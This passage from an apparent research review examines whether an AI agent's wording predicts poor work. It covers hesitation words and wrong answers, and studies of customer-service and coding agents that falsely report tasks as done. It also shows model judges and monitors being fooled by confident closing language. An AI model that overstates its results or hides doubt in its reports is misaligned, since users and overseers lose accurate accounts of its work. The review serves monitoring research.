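Monroe and colleagues argue against using classifiers for their own problem because a senator's party influences the choice of words, not the other way round, and because the party is already known, so there is nothing to predict. With agents, prediction would be useful because nobody knows the quality of a new session. But the point about the direction of influence still applies, since a classifier can predict poor work from words that do nothing to cause it.

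TF-IDF needs many separate documents. If a researcher pools all the bad text into one document and all the good text into another, every word that appears in both has its score multiplied by ln(2/2), which is zero. That leaves only the words found in one document, most of which are rare words that appear there by chance.

### Why a strong association can make a weak alarm

All of these methods can find phrases that are much more common in bad turns, but an alarm based on such a phrase may still be wrong most of the time. The two standard measures of an alarm are precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and recall, which is the share of bad cases that it flags.

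Suppose 10% of the turns in a collection are bad, and a phrase appears in 30% of bad turns and 5% of good ones. The phrase is six times as common in bad turns, which is a strong association. Out of 1,000 turns, 100 are bad and 30 of those contain the phrase, while 900 are good and 45 of those contain it. Flagging every turn that contains the phrase would therefore flag 75 turns, of which 30 are bad, for a precision of 40%. It would miss 70 of the 100 bad turns, for a recall of 30%.

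Precision falls as poor work gets rarer. If only 1% of turns are bad, the same phrase has a precision of about 6%, although its association with poor work is just as strong and its recall is still 30%.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a real alarm with this problem in *FrogNano*. They trained a small coding agent called FrogNano and wanted to know how often it tried to cheat. They wrote simple rules that searched its commands, code changes and claims of success for anything suspicious. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and a panel of model judges confirmed 31 of those as attempts to cheat, a precision of 5.7%. (The paper elsewhere puts attempts at 3.07% of runs, which would imply a precision of about 14%.) Many of the false alarms were ordinary programming, such as looking through a project's history to find when a bug appeared.

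These rules were still useful. Kim and colleagues made them deliberately broad, because the judges only had to examine about a fifth of the runs. In the invented example, someone who reads the 75 flagged turns will find 30 bad ones, compared with 7 or 8 in 75 turns picked at random. A phrase with 40% precision is a good way to decide what to read first, but if it were used to stop an agent automatically, most of the interruptions would be mistakes.

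Requiring more evidence raises precision but lowers recall. If a second phrase has the same rates as the first, and the two appear independently within bad turns and within good turns, both will appear in 9% of bad turns and 0.25% of good ones. If 10% of turns are bad, an alarm that requires both phrases has a precision of 80% but a recall of only 9%. Real phrases tend to appear together, so the gain in precision is usually smaller. Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea to their list of common words. A single "maybe" is weak evidence, so their system brings in the larger model only after three consecutive steps that each contain a hesitation phrase.

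### Guarding against lucky finds

The usual 5% threshold lets too many phrases through by chance when a search covers thousands of them. The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 phrases, this raises the required z-score from 1.96 to about 4.6. "Workaround" passes with a z-score of 6.5, but fails when adjusting for repetition within sessions lowers its score to 3.3.

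A milder remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries on the final list. A researcher who plans to test every candidate again might accept a rate of 10%. Monroe and colleagues mark the 1.96 threshold on their charts, but they acknowledge that their z-scores don't clearly separate words that matter from words that don't.

It also helps to run the search on data where there should be nothing to find. Monroe and colleagues did this with Senate speeches about sports, using a stricter version of their method that sets most differences to exactly zero. Very few words came out as even slightly partisan. With transcripts, a researcher can shuffle the labels among sessions and repeat the search a few hundred times. If the shuffled labels often produce a top z-score of 5, then a candidate that scores 5 with the real labels could easily be due to chance.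 Shuffling whole sessions also accounts for words repeated within a session, because all their uses there get the same label.

#### Keeping the search and the test apart

Researchers can easily end up testing candidates on some of the same data they used to find them. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a predictor on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. But they had picked its 25 words for scoring low on both benchmarks, and they describe no separate set of responses for that choice. Their test results are therefore probably somewhat too good, even where they trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. Zhao and colleagues took their phrases from AIME24 and then used AIME24 as one of their test sets, although they also tested on problems they hadn't used to build the list.

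Splitting sessions at random into training and test sets isn't enough either. Benchmarks usually contain many attempts at each task, and those attempts share names, products and amounts of money. If agents nearly always fail a task about a cancelled flight to Denver, a classifier can learn that "Denver" predicts failure, and it will score well on the test set because other attempts at the same task end up there.

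The solution is to put all attempts at a task on the same side of the split. Advani measured the effect using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one (0.5 is chance). The logistic regression scored 0.913 with a random split and 0.849 when no task appeared on both sides. The detector still did much better than chance, but the random split had overstated its performance.

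#### Comparing attempts at the same task

Splitting by task stops a classifier from memorising tasks, but it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. Removing that effect requires comparing passed and failed attempts at the same task.

When each task has one passed and one failed attempt, only the tasks where exactly one of the two contains the phrase count. Suppose the phrase appears only in the failed attempt for 40 tasks and only in the passed attempt for 20. If it were unrelated to the outcome, the split should be close to 30 and 30. The z-score is (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), or about 2.6, which is fairly good evidence for a single phrase that the researcher chose in advance, but far too weak for the highest-scoring of 10,000 phrases.

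Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison using attempts from FrogNano's training, where the agent tried each task several times. They grouped attempts from the same task and stage of training, and found 1,415 groups that contained both passes and failures. They averaged the passes and the failures separately within each group and gave every group equal weight. They then used pattern matching to look for several types of language, including planning, diagnosis, uncertainty, reconsideration and the intention to verify.

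None of those five types differed in frequency by more than 1.7 percentage points between passed and failed attempts. Confident language at the end was 7.0 points more common in passes, but it also appeared in 65.1% of failures. Its absence is only weak evidence of failure, because if half of all attempts fail, an attempt without it fails about 56% of the time. The agent's actions were slightly more informative than its language. Passed attempts were 8.1 points more likely to include a test after the final edit.

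This is a strong reason to be cautious about candidates found in pooled data, because most people would expect expressions of uncertainty and reconsideration to predict failure. Verbal tells could still exist, since FrogNano is a very small model and a broad category such as "uncertainty" could contain one informative phrase among many useless ones. The labels also came from tests of the finished code, so the comparison covers failure in general rather than corner-cutting, overclaiming or giving up specifically.

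Logs of everyday sessions rarely contain two attempts at the same task. The nearest substitute is to compare sessions of similar length from the same project and model, but their tasks can still differ in difficulty. When it matters whether a particular phrase predicts poor work, it is better to take some of the tasks where it appeared and have the agent repeat each one several times.

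## Hesitation words in reasoning and wrong answers

Researchers have measured the link between hesitation and wrong answers more thoroughly than any other link between a model's words and the quality of its work. Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, where responses can be checked against an answer key.

A wrong answer becomes overclaiming when the model's reasoning contains doubt that its confident answer leaves out. Being wrong is not in itself cutting a corner. For example, a coding agent's reasoning might include "I'm guessing the cache causes this", while its final report states as a fact that the cache caused the bug. The user needed to know that this was a guess.

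### An early result from two models

In August 2025, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues published an early measurement, using DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the models' relative accuracy (1 is average) when their reasoning contained "guess", "stuck" or "hard", three of the words most closely linked to errors.

| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, HLE | Claude, HLE |
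| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

DeepSeek-R1 answered 72.5% of Omni-MATH questions correctly, but only about 30% of those where it wrote "guess" in its reasoning. Claude's accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 55%, so its answers were still more likely to be right than wrong when its reasoning included "guess". The HLE figures have margins of error of 0.23 to 0.32, and Claude's HLE scores for "stuck" and "hard" are compatible with no effect.

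Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also measured hedging in general. They calculated the share of sentences in each response's reasoning that contained at least one expression from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "probably". More hedging was associated with lower accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark, but the correlations were small. The list includes "would", "rather" and "usually", which often express no doubt, and this may have weakened the result.

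| Model and benchmark | Overall accuracy | Correlation between hedging and accuracy | Expected accuracy with much more hedging than usual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 62% |
| Claude, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | −0.10 | 6% |
| Claude, HLE | 9.2% | −0.04 (not significant) | 8% |

The last column uses each correlation to predict whether a single answer is right. It assumes a straight-line relationship and a hedging rate one standard deviation above average, which is more hedging than in about five out of six responses. Even with the strongest of the four correlations, an answer with that much hedging would probably still be right. A correlation of −0.24 means that hedging accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right.

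A rule based on only the five words most consistently linked to errors did better than the long list. It marks an answer wrong if the reasoning contains any of them. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On Omni-MATH, it flagged 317 of 517 wrong answers (61%), but also 160 of 517 right ones (31%). At the models' actual accuracy, about 45% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 29% of all answers. On HLE, the same calculation gives 94%, compared with 91%, so the rule adds very little when nearly all answers are wrong.

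### Why words of doubt are more informative than words of confidence

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no word that was reliably associated with correct answers. Only "so" scored above average for both models on both benchmarks, and they attributed that to chance.

Part of the reason is that responses containing a word found in 95% of all responses can be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as accurate as the average, even if every response without the word is wrong. Models also normally use words like "so" and "therefore" when writing out a solution, whether it is right or wrong. A word like "stuck" appears in far fewer responses, so their accuracy can differ much more from the average.

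A lack of expressed doubt seems to be a better sign of a correct answer than expressed confidence. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven newer models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They built a separate list of hedging expressions for each model from 90 samples of its reasoning, since models express doubt differently. The reasoning contained no hedging in 1,384 of 5,455 responses, and 96.1% of those answers were right. Accuracy across all responses was about 80%, which implies about 75% for responses with some hedging.

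How useful this is depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 53.3% of its responses without hedges, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only 0.9% without them, so accepting only responses without hedges would exclude almost all of Gemini's. Both providers show users only a summary of the reasoning, and summarising may also affect which hedges appear.

### Difficulty and length as rival explanations

Question difficulty or response length could entirely explain the link between hesitation and errors, including in the 2025 result. Hedging expressions appeared in about 10% of sentences in a typical Omni-MATH response and 20% in a typical HLE response, so the models hedged more on harder questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues didn't compare several attempts at the same question, and they acknowledge that the words might just be more common around harder problems. Adding length to their 25-word predictor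 made it worse, but length could still explain the result because the number of listed words in a response already partly reflects its length. Pandey and colleagues didn't compare attempts at the same question either, so their accurate, hedge-free answers may mostly be to easy questions.

#### Explanations of classroom labels

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, for example restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. The models also wrote a short explanation of each label. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with those of trained educators.

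Tentative words such as "might" and "could", and words such as "think", "realize" and "know", were more common in explanations of wrong labels. "But", "however" and similar words showed no significant difference in frequency. Words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common with correct labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. This signal is tiny in texts this short, since even the higher rate is only about one such word in every 28 explanations of 20 words each.

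The paper interprets "think" and "realize" as a model narrating its own thoughts when it lacks a clear argument, but the quoted examples suggest that some of these words describe the lesson instead. One explanation of a wrong label describes a teacher who asks students to explain "their thinking", which refers to the students' thoughts. In the paper's example of hedging, the model wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating", but "might" is part of the idea that the teacher is rephrasing. Such words may therefore appear with wrong labels because some lesson content is harder to label.

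The study does not control for how hard each utterance was to label. Explanations of wrong labels were longer than those of correct labels for most categories, but shorter for the category in which teachers get students to respond to each other's ideas. A classifier that used all the words detected errors fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). It did best on labels from GPT-5 and o3, and worst on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

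#### Responses of similar length

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) accounted for response length. They had Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, attempt each AIME24 mathematics problem 32 times. They sorted the 960 responses into five groups by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group.

The clearest difference was in recomputation, where the model works out the same number three or more times. Among the shortest responses, wrong ones had 14.6 instances per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. The gap persisted in every length group except the longest. Self-contradicting phrases like "which is impossible" and "can't be right" were also more common in wrong responses than in right ones of similar length, but the gap was smaller and the phrases appeared less than once per 2,000 words. Hedges such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure" appeared about once per 200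 words whether the answer was right or wrong.

The best signal in this study is therefore a repeated number, which a search for phrases would miss. Problem difficulty could still explain this signal, because each group mixes easy and hard problems. That mix also makes the lack of a difference in hedging more surprising. If hard problems produced both hedging and errors, hedging should have been more common in wrong answers, even if it didn't predict errors among equally hard problems.

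The paper's main text also reports that abandonment phrases, which announce a change of approach (such as "dead end" and "let me try another"), are 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong responses. This is a much larger gap than most studies find. An appendix gives the same ratio for a single word on the abandonment list, "alternatively". Neither figure covers self-contradiction or recomputation.

Length alone could produce a ratio of that size, because abandonment is a raw count per response. On hard problems, Nemotron-4B tended either to finish within 2,000 tokens (word fragments), with 88% accuracy, or to continue for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy. If it wrote "alternatively" at the same rate throughout, the long responses would contain at least five times as many uses of the word as the short ones. The paper concludes that wrong responses contain more abandonment even at comparable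 length, but its appendix describes the rates as small and treats recomputation as the main signal.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) accounts for length by comparing responses at the same relative point, such as halfway through. Wrong responses still contained more backtracking at most points, especially near the end. But the first substantial burst of backtracking usually came earlier in right responses. On AIME24, it came after about 2,000 words in right responses and about 3,000 in wrong ones. Early backtracking therefore seems to be a much weaker warning of a wrong answer than backtracking near the end.

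#### Attempts at the same question

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same question from two distilled DeepSeek models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers generated 100 responses to each question and counted hedging markers, such as "perhaps" and "might", and what the paper calls thinking markers, which are "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". They then divided the counts by the length of the response. Wrong responses had a higher density of both kinds of marker. This is good evidence that neither the difficulty of the question nor the length of the response fully explains the link between these words and wrong answers, at least in these models.

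The same paper's prediction results are weaker evidence. A classifier based on the markers reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models, but a program that labels every response "right" would get the same scores if 60% and 76% of the responses, respectively, were right. The classifier also pooled the questions, so its scores could partly reflect differences in difficulty, which the earlier comparison had removed.

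Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) conducted a broader study of the same kind, covering ten models, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They generated 16 responses to each of 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. A judge model marked the parts of each response that checked, restated or undid earlier work, which the researchers call review. They subtracted each question's average from the results for its 16 responses, so a response counted as heavy on review only relative to other attempts at the same question.

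For most models, more review was associated with lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on the mathematics problems, where its more accurate responses contained more review. A phrase such as "let me check" could therefore be a bad sign in one model and a good sign in another. The relationship was also less consistent on easier questions.

Feng and colleagues found that the share of reasoning steps belonging to abandoned attempts was a stronger predictor. It correlated with errors in all ten models, including Claude. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers deleted the failed attempts from wrong responses and had the model continue from the edited text, so failed attempts also seem to cause some errors. Hesitation words might therefore predict errors partly because they tend to accompany failed attempts, which then lead to further mistakes.

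*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong responses, controlling for the question, the model and the response length. On visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule for changing a coloured grid, wrong responses contained 0.43 more markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters, or about one extra every 400 words. On a test of relational reasoning, wrong responses were more repetitive instead. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so those results are less reliable.

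This control is weaker than it sounds because the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so it compares different models on the same puzzle. A puzzle that is easy for most models may be hard for one, and that difficulty would make the model both hesitate and fail.

Question difficulty probably explains a good part of the link between hesitation words and wrong answers in pooled data, but the same-question comparisons suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The remaining link seems small and depends on the model and the marker. Coding agents have shown little sign of it so far. When Kim and colleagues compared passed and failed attempts at the same tasks, expressions of uncertainty were almost equally common in both.

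These counts all measure how often words appear, so they don't show whether a "wait" marks real reconsideration. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls its count of backtracking phrases a surface measure because the count had not yet been checked against hand labels.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Wrong answers often sound as confident as right ones, even when the reasoning contains signs of trouble. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked both models how confident they were in each final answer, then marked each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence. On Omni-MATH, this procedure marked 482 of 517 wrong answers and 497 of 517 right ones as right, so stated confidence must have averaged roughly 93% for wrong answers and 96% for right ones. Applied to the reasoning, the five-word rule had flagged 61% of wrong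 answers in the same benchmark.

Newer models may be better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as their best measure of hedging. Each had an AUROC of 0.75, and combining them raised it to 0.79. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

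Users rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so the doubt it expresses unprompted may matter more. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. One incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?", which doesn't name the chief, Geronimo. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

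Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. The models still hedged wrong answers more often than right ones after the researchers allowed for variation between questions and models, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. But 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

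Reasoning may make the final answer look more certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that work with both images and text. As these models reasoned, the probability they assigned to their final answers rose almost equally for right and wrong answers. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that reasoning removed most of the useful uncertainty from such models' answers, but that the reasoning text still helped predict errors. Both studies measured probabilities, so they don't show how often a model's wording leaves out its uncertainty.

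### What punishing honest doubt would cost

If a developer penalised the word "guess" because it predicts errors, many of the penalties would fall on right answers. The five-word rule flags 31% of right answers on Omni-MATH, and because the models were right most of the time, more than half of all the answers it flags there would be right.

Penalising hedges in final answers would also remove a warning. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If training removed the hedges without improving the models' knowledge, the models would make just as many mistakes, and users would lose their only warning about a quarter of them. Some honest mistakes would then count as overclaiming under the definition at the start of this section.

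Ordinary scoring already pushes models in this direction. Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess when a benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer. On the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, which would earn nothing on a test that counts only right answers. When they guessed, they were right 48% of the time. A model that always guessed would probably score higher while giving users many more wrong answers.

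Some hesitation also helps a model correct itself. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Nemotron-4B to avoid only the reflection that led it away from a right answer. It wrote phrases such as "can't be right" 13% more often than a version with ordinary training, and its average accuracy was slightly higher (59.4% compared with 58.1%). Penalizing all such phrases would have discouraged useful corrections as well as useless ones.

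Penalizing hedging could also make it less useful for detecting wrong answers. Pandey and colleagues warn that a model or prompt that suppresses hedging could distort their score, and they haven't tested how reliable the score would be in that case. Their rule accepts any answer whose reasoning contains no hedges, so if a model learned to avoid hedging, the rule would accept all its answers, including the wrong ones.

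## Completion language and false claims of success

An agent that leaves its doubts out of the final report often uses completion language instead, such as "your refund has been successfully processed", "you're all set" or "done". These phrases are hard to use as a sign of false success, because an agent that did process the refund will usually write the same thing.

### Advani's customer-service conversations

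In June 2026, Advani tested whether a detector could separate false successes from real ones. The main data are 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The conversations cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct state.

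Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the agent's last message for two sets of patterns. One set covers completion phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". The other covers admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". The 616 failures that matched only the first set counted as false successes, and the 753 that matched only the second counted as honest failures. The remaining 361 matched both sets or neither and counted as ambiguous.

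| Domain | True successes | Failures | False successes as a share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% |

In telecom, the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem is fixed. Advani suggests this may discourage false claims, but one domain isn't enough to show it.

Human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The sample left out the ambiguous cases, so it doesn't show how many false successes the patterns missed. For example, "I've cancelled your reservation" matches neither set of patterns, so a false claim in those words would count as ambiguous. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, but part of that gap may come from how each model words its claims.

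Advani then trained three detectors to tell the 616 false successes from the 8,146 true ones. Two of them, a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, used TF-IDF features, and the third was a small neural language model. On tasks held out from training, the detectors scored an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85.

Model judges did much worse. Advani had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini read a smaller set of conversations and decide whether the agent had completed the task. Advani also varied the prompts, for instance by adding a checklist or removing the agent's last message. The best combination, Sonnet without the last message, scored 0.64. Giving three of the judges the benchmark's list of expected actions didn't help; the best of them scored 0.63.

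A reviewer with time to read 10% of the conversations would find 72% of the false successes using the decision trees' flags and 13% using Sonnet's. The decision trees' flags were right about seven times as often as random picks, while Sonnet's were only slightly better than random. The paper's precision figures for this setting (58% for Sonnet and 50% for the decision trees) are misleading to compare, because the published results imply that nearly half of Sonnet's test conversations were false successes, compared with 7% of the decision trees'.

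### Which words separated true from false success?

Advani's appendix lists the 30 features that contributed most to the decision trees. "Has been" comes first and "successfully" second, followed by phrases such as "refund of", "I cannot", "is now" and "to a human". The list doesn't show whether a feature such as "successfully" made the trees more or less likely to classify a conversation as a false success.

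Advani's definition of false success may explain much of the list. It requires a completion phrase in the last message and excludes "I cannot". True successes didn't have to meet either condition. For example, a true success can contain "I cannot" when an agent correctly refuses a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. A detector can therefore learn to associate "I cannot" with good work because the training data left out failures that the agent admitted.

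Suppose a detector only reproduces the labelling rule, flagging every conversation whose last message contains a completion phrase and no admission. It will flag all the false successes. If it also flags a share p of the true successes, its AUROC is 1 − p/2. With p at 35%, that is about 0.83, which is what Advani's detectors scored. The paper doesn't report p, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the detectors learned anything beyond the rule.

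Any detector that reads words can also use the topic as a shortcut, because telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. A rule that only checked whether the conversation was about telecom would have an AUROC of 0.71. The decision trees still scored 0.83 on the judges' smaller test set, which Advani tried to balance across domains. They probably do more than recognise telecom, although 15 false telecom successes are too few to balance the domains exactly.

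When Advani trained the detectors on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best average was 0.70. This test removes the telecom shortcut, but it also changes the vocabulary, so it may understate how well the detectors work within one domain.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found similar shortcuts in 660 runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Counting an agent's steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.72, because failing runs tend to be longer. A search for phrases that signal giving up scored only 0.59 on a related set of runs. A monitor that compared each run's text with the text of successful runs scored 0.81 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's lines, but 0.55 when another model wrote them. Most failures in this study were handovers rather than false claims, so it doesn't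 directly test completion language. It does show that a detector that seems to rely on an agent's wording can partly depend on something else. Advani reports no comparison with length or step count.

### Do Advani's controls rule out circularity?

Advani ran three checks for circularity.

In the first, Advani removed the 30 most important features and retrained the decision trees. The AUROC on a random split barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.939. This is weak evidence, because those features carried only 22% of the total importance and 1,859 features had some influence. Many of the remaining features could replace the removed ones. For example, the word "been", which wasn't removed, provides nearly the same information as "has been".

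In the second, better check, a detector trained on everything except the last message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the last message alone. Something earlier in the conversation must therefore predict the label. But both scores are close to the detectors' scores on a random split and well above the 0.83 for unseen tasks, so the detector may have recognised tasks that agents usually fail, or conversations about telecom. The earlier text also includes the customer's messages and the tool results, so this check can't show that the agent's own words predicted the label.

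The third check uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. Some of these agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and the benchmark's tests show whether the task is complete. Advani collected 1,879 failed runs with a status. In 1,425 of them (75.8%), the agent reported success. These labels required no interpretation of wording, so this is good evidence that false success is not just a product of the patterns used for tau2-bench.

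The AppWorld detector scored 0.95 on unseen tasks, but it uses only the sequence of API calls, the requests that the agent sends to the apps. In false successes, the agent often looked up information repeatedly, such as payment cards or past transactions, and finished without changing anything. In honest failures, it more often tried repeatedly to place an order. These patterns are in the agent's behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that its wording can reveal a false success.

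The 0.95 is also less useful than the tau2-bench score because it measures how well the detector separates agents that falsely reported success from agents that admitted failure. A user can already tell those apart perfectly by reading the status field, but still needs to know which reports of success are false.

A small experiment in the appendix comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident claim of completion and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. "I'm unable to process this refund" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." The rewrite turned all 50 conversations into false successes, so the detector was correct when it labeled one that way, although the paper counts that label as an error. The detector applied the label to only 10 of the 50, so adding confident wording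 to a failed conversation was usually not enough to trigger it.

Advani's study is therefore good evidence that agents often claim success falsely, and fair evidence that a text detector can find many of these claims in a familiar setting. It doesn't identify a phrase that is more common in false successes than in true ones.

### Why the judges did badly

Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as proof that the work is complete. When shown one false success and one honest failure, judges usually rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed, although both had. They rated the false success as more likely to have failed in only 18% to 30% of pairs. Their average failure scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were also 0.27 to 0.36 lower for conversations with completion phrases than for those with admissions.

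The rewriting experiment directly supports this explanation. GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 conversations (24%) when only the wording of the last message changed. That is a serious weakness in a monitor, because the agent's actions hadn't changed.

Closing language can't be the whole explanation. Removing the last message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08 each. Another version of the prompt removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The best judge still scored only 0.61, and all five still rated honest failures as more likely to have failed. The judges were evidently also bad at working out from the tool results whether the agent had done the right thing. This may be partly because the only text format the paper describes cuts each tool result to 300 characters.

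On AppWorld, Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed its task, and measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. Every run in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" with equal confidence each time and scored 0.5. The best judge's score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that judges fail. Comparing it with the detector's 0.95 is meaningless, and only the tau2-bench comparison is evidence against judges.

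That comparison is also dated, since its newest judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reports results that imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus model when judging whether web agents had succeeded.

Those judges saw the agent's steps and the text of the final web page, so they could compare the claim with the result. Web tasks differ too much from customer service for these results to show how the same models would do on Advani's conversations, but a ceiling of 0.65 doesn't apply to model judges in general.

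### "Done" and other claims in coding reports

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of false claims in everyday programming. They could classify 339 of the false claims that agents had conceded when challenged, based on the records.

Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. Others misreported something the agent had observed (13.3%), credited work to the wrong file, feature or version (8.3%), or gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%). A few claims belong to more than one category. The count includes only errors that developers noticed, so less visible kinds of false claim may be more common than the percentages suggest.

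Some of the overstatements are stock phrases that report partly finished work as complete. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) hadn't changed. Another wrote "All changes are in place" after updating one form on a page, though other controls on the same page still had the old design.

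Other false claims contain no completion phrase. One agent reported that its code filtered out certain sessions before displaying a list, but under some conditions it did not. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and wrote that the plugin "should start normally", but it failed the next time the developer tried to start it. A search for confident phrases would miss the first claim and might count "should" in the second as a sign of caution.

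Of the 435 randomly sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Yang and colleagues didn't count phrases in faithful and unfaithful reports, so we can't tell from their study whether "Done" predicts an unfaithful claim.

### Checking claims against the records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into individual claims and compare each one with the record of the agent's earlier work. Its instructions draw on the error categories from the first part of the study. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

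The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDetector | 93.06% | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Simple request | 80.42% | 78.75% | 59.71% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The simple request missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims, although the model could search the full record. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the simple request didn't.

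FaithDetector also raises some false alarms. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it. The 93.06% may also be somewhat too high, since the researchers acknowledge that their annotations could share errors with the detector.

Access to the records is only part of what makes a judge useful, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed with a simulated support desk. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 cases the fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't tell these runs from the correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the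 100 correct ones.

But this judge was poor at checking the reply itself. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise or claim to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" when the records mentioned no subscription. The judge flagged only nine of these runs. Eight of the nine contained the same sentence about a voucher, and the judge caught one of the 42 runs with other inventions. A judge that checks whether the agent followed the procedure can still accept a false report, so it needs explicit instructions to check the report's claims.

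Some monitors also examine the finished work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing the best of five attempts at a command-line task, using the same model for both. On the 36 tasks with both passed and failed attempts, scoring the transcripts selected a passed attempt 24 times. Inspecting the files and running checks on them selected one 30 times, although a tie for first place counted as correct if it included a passed attempt.

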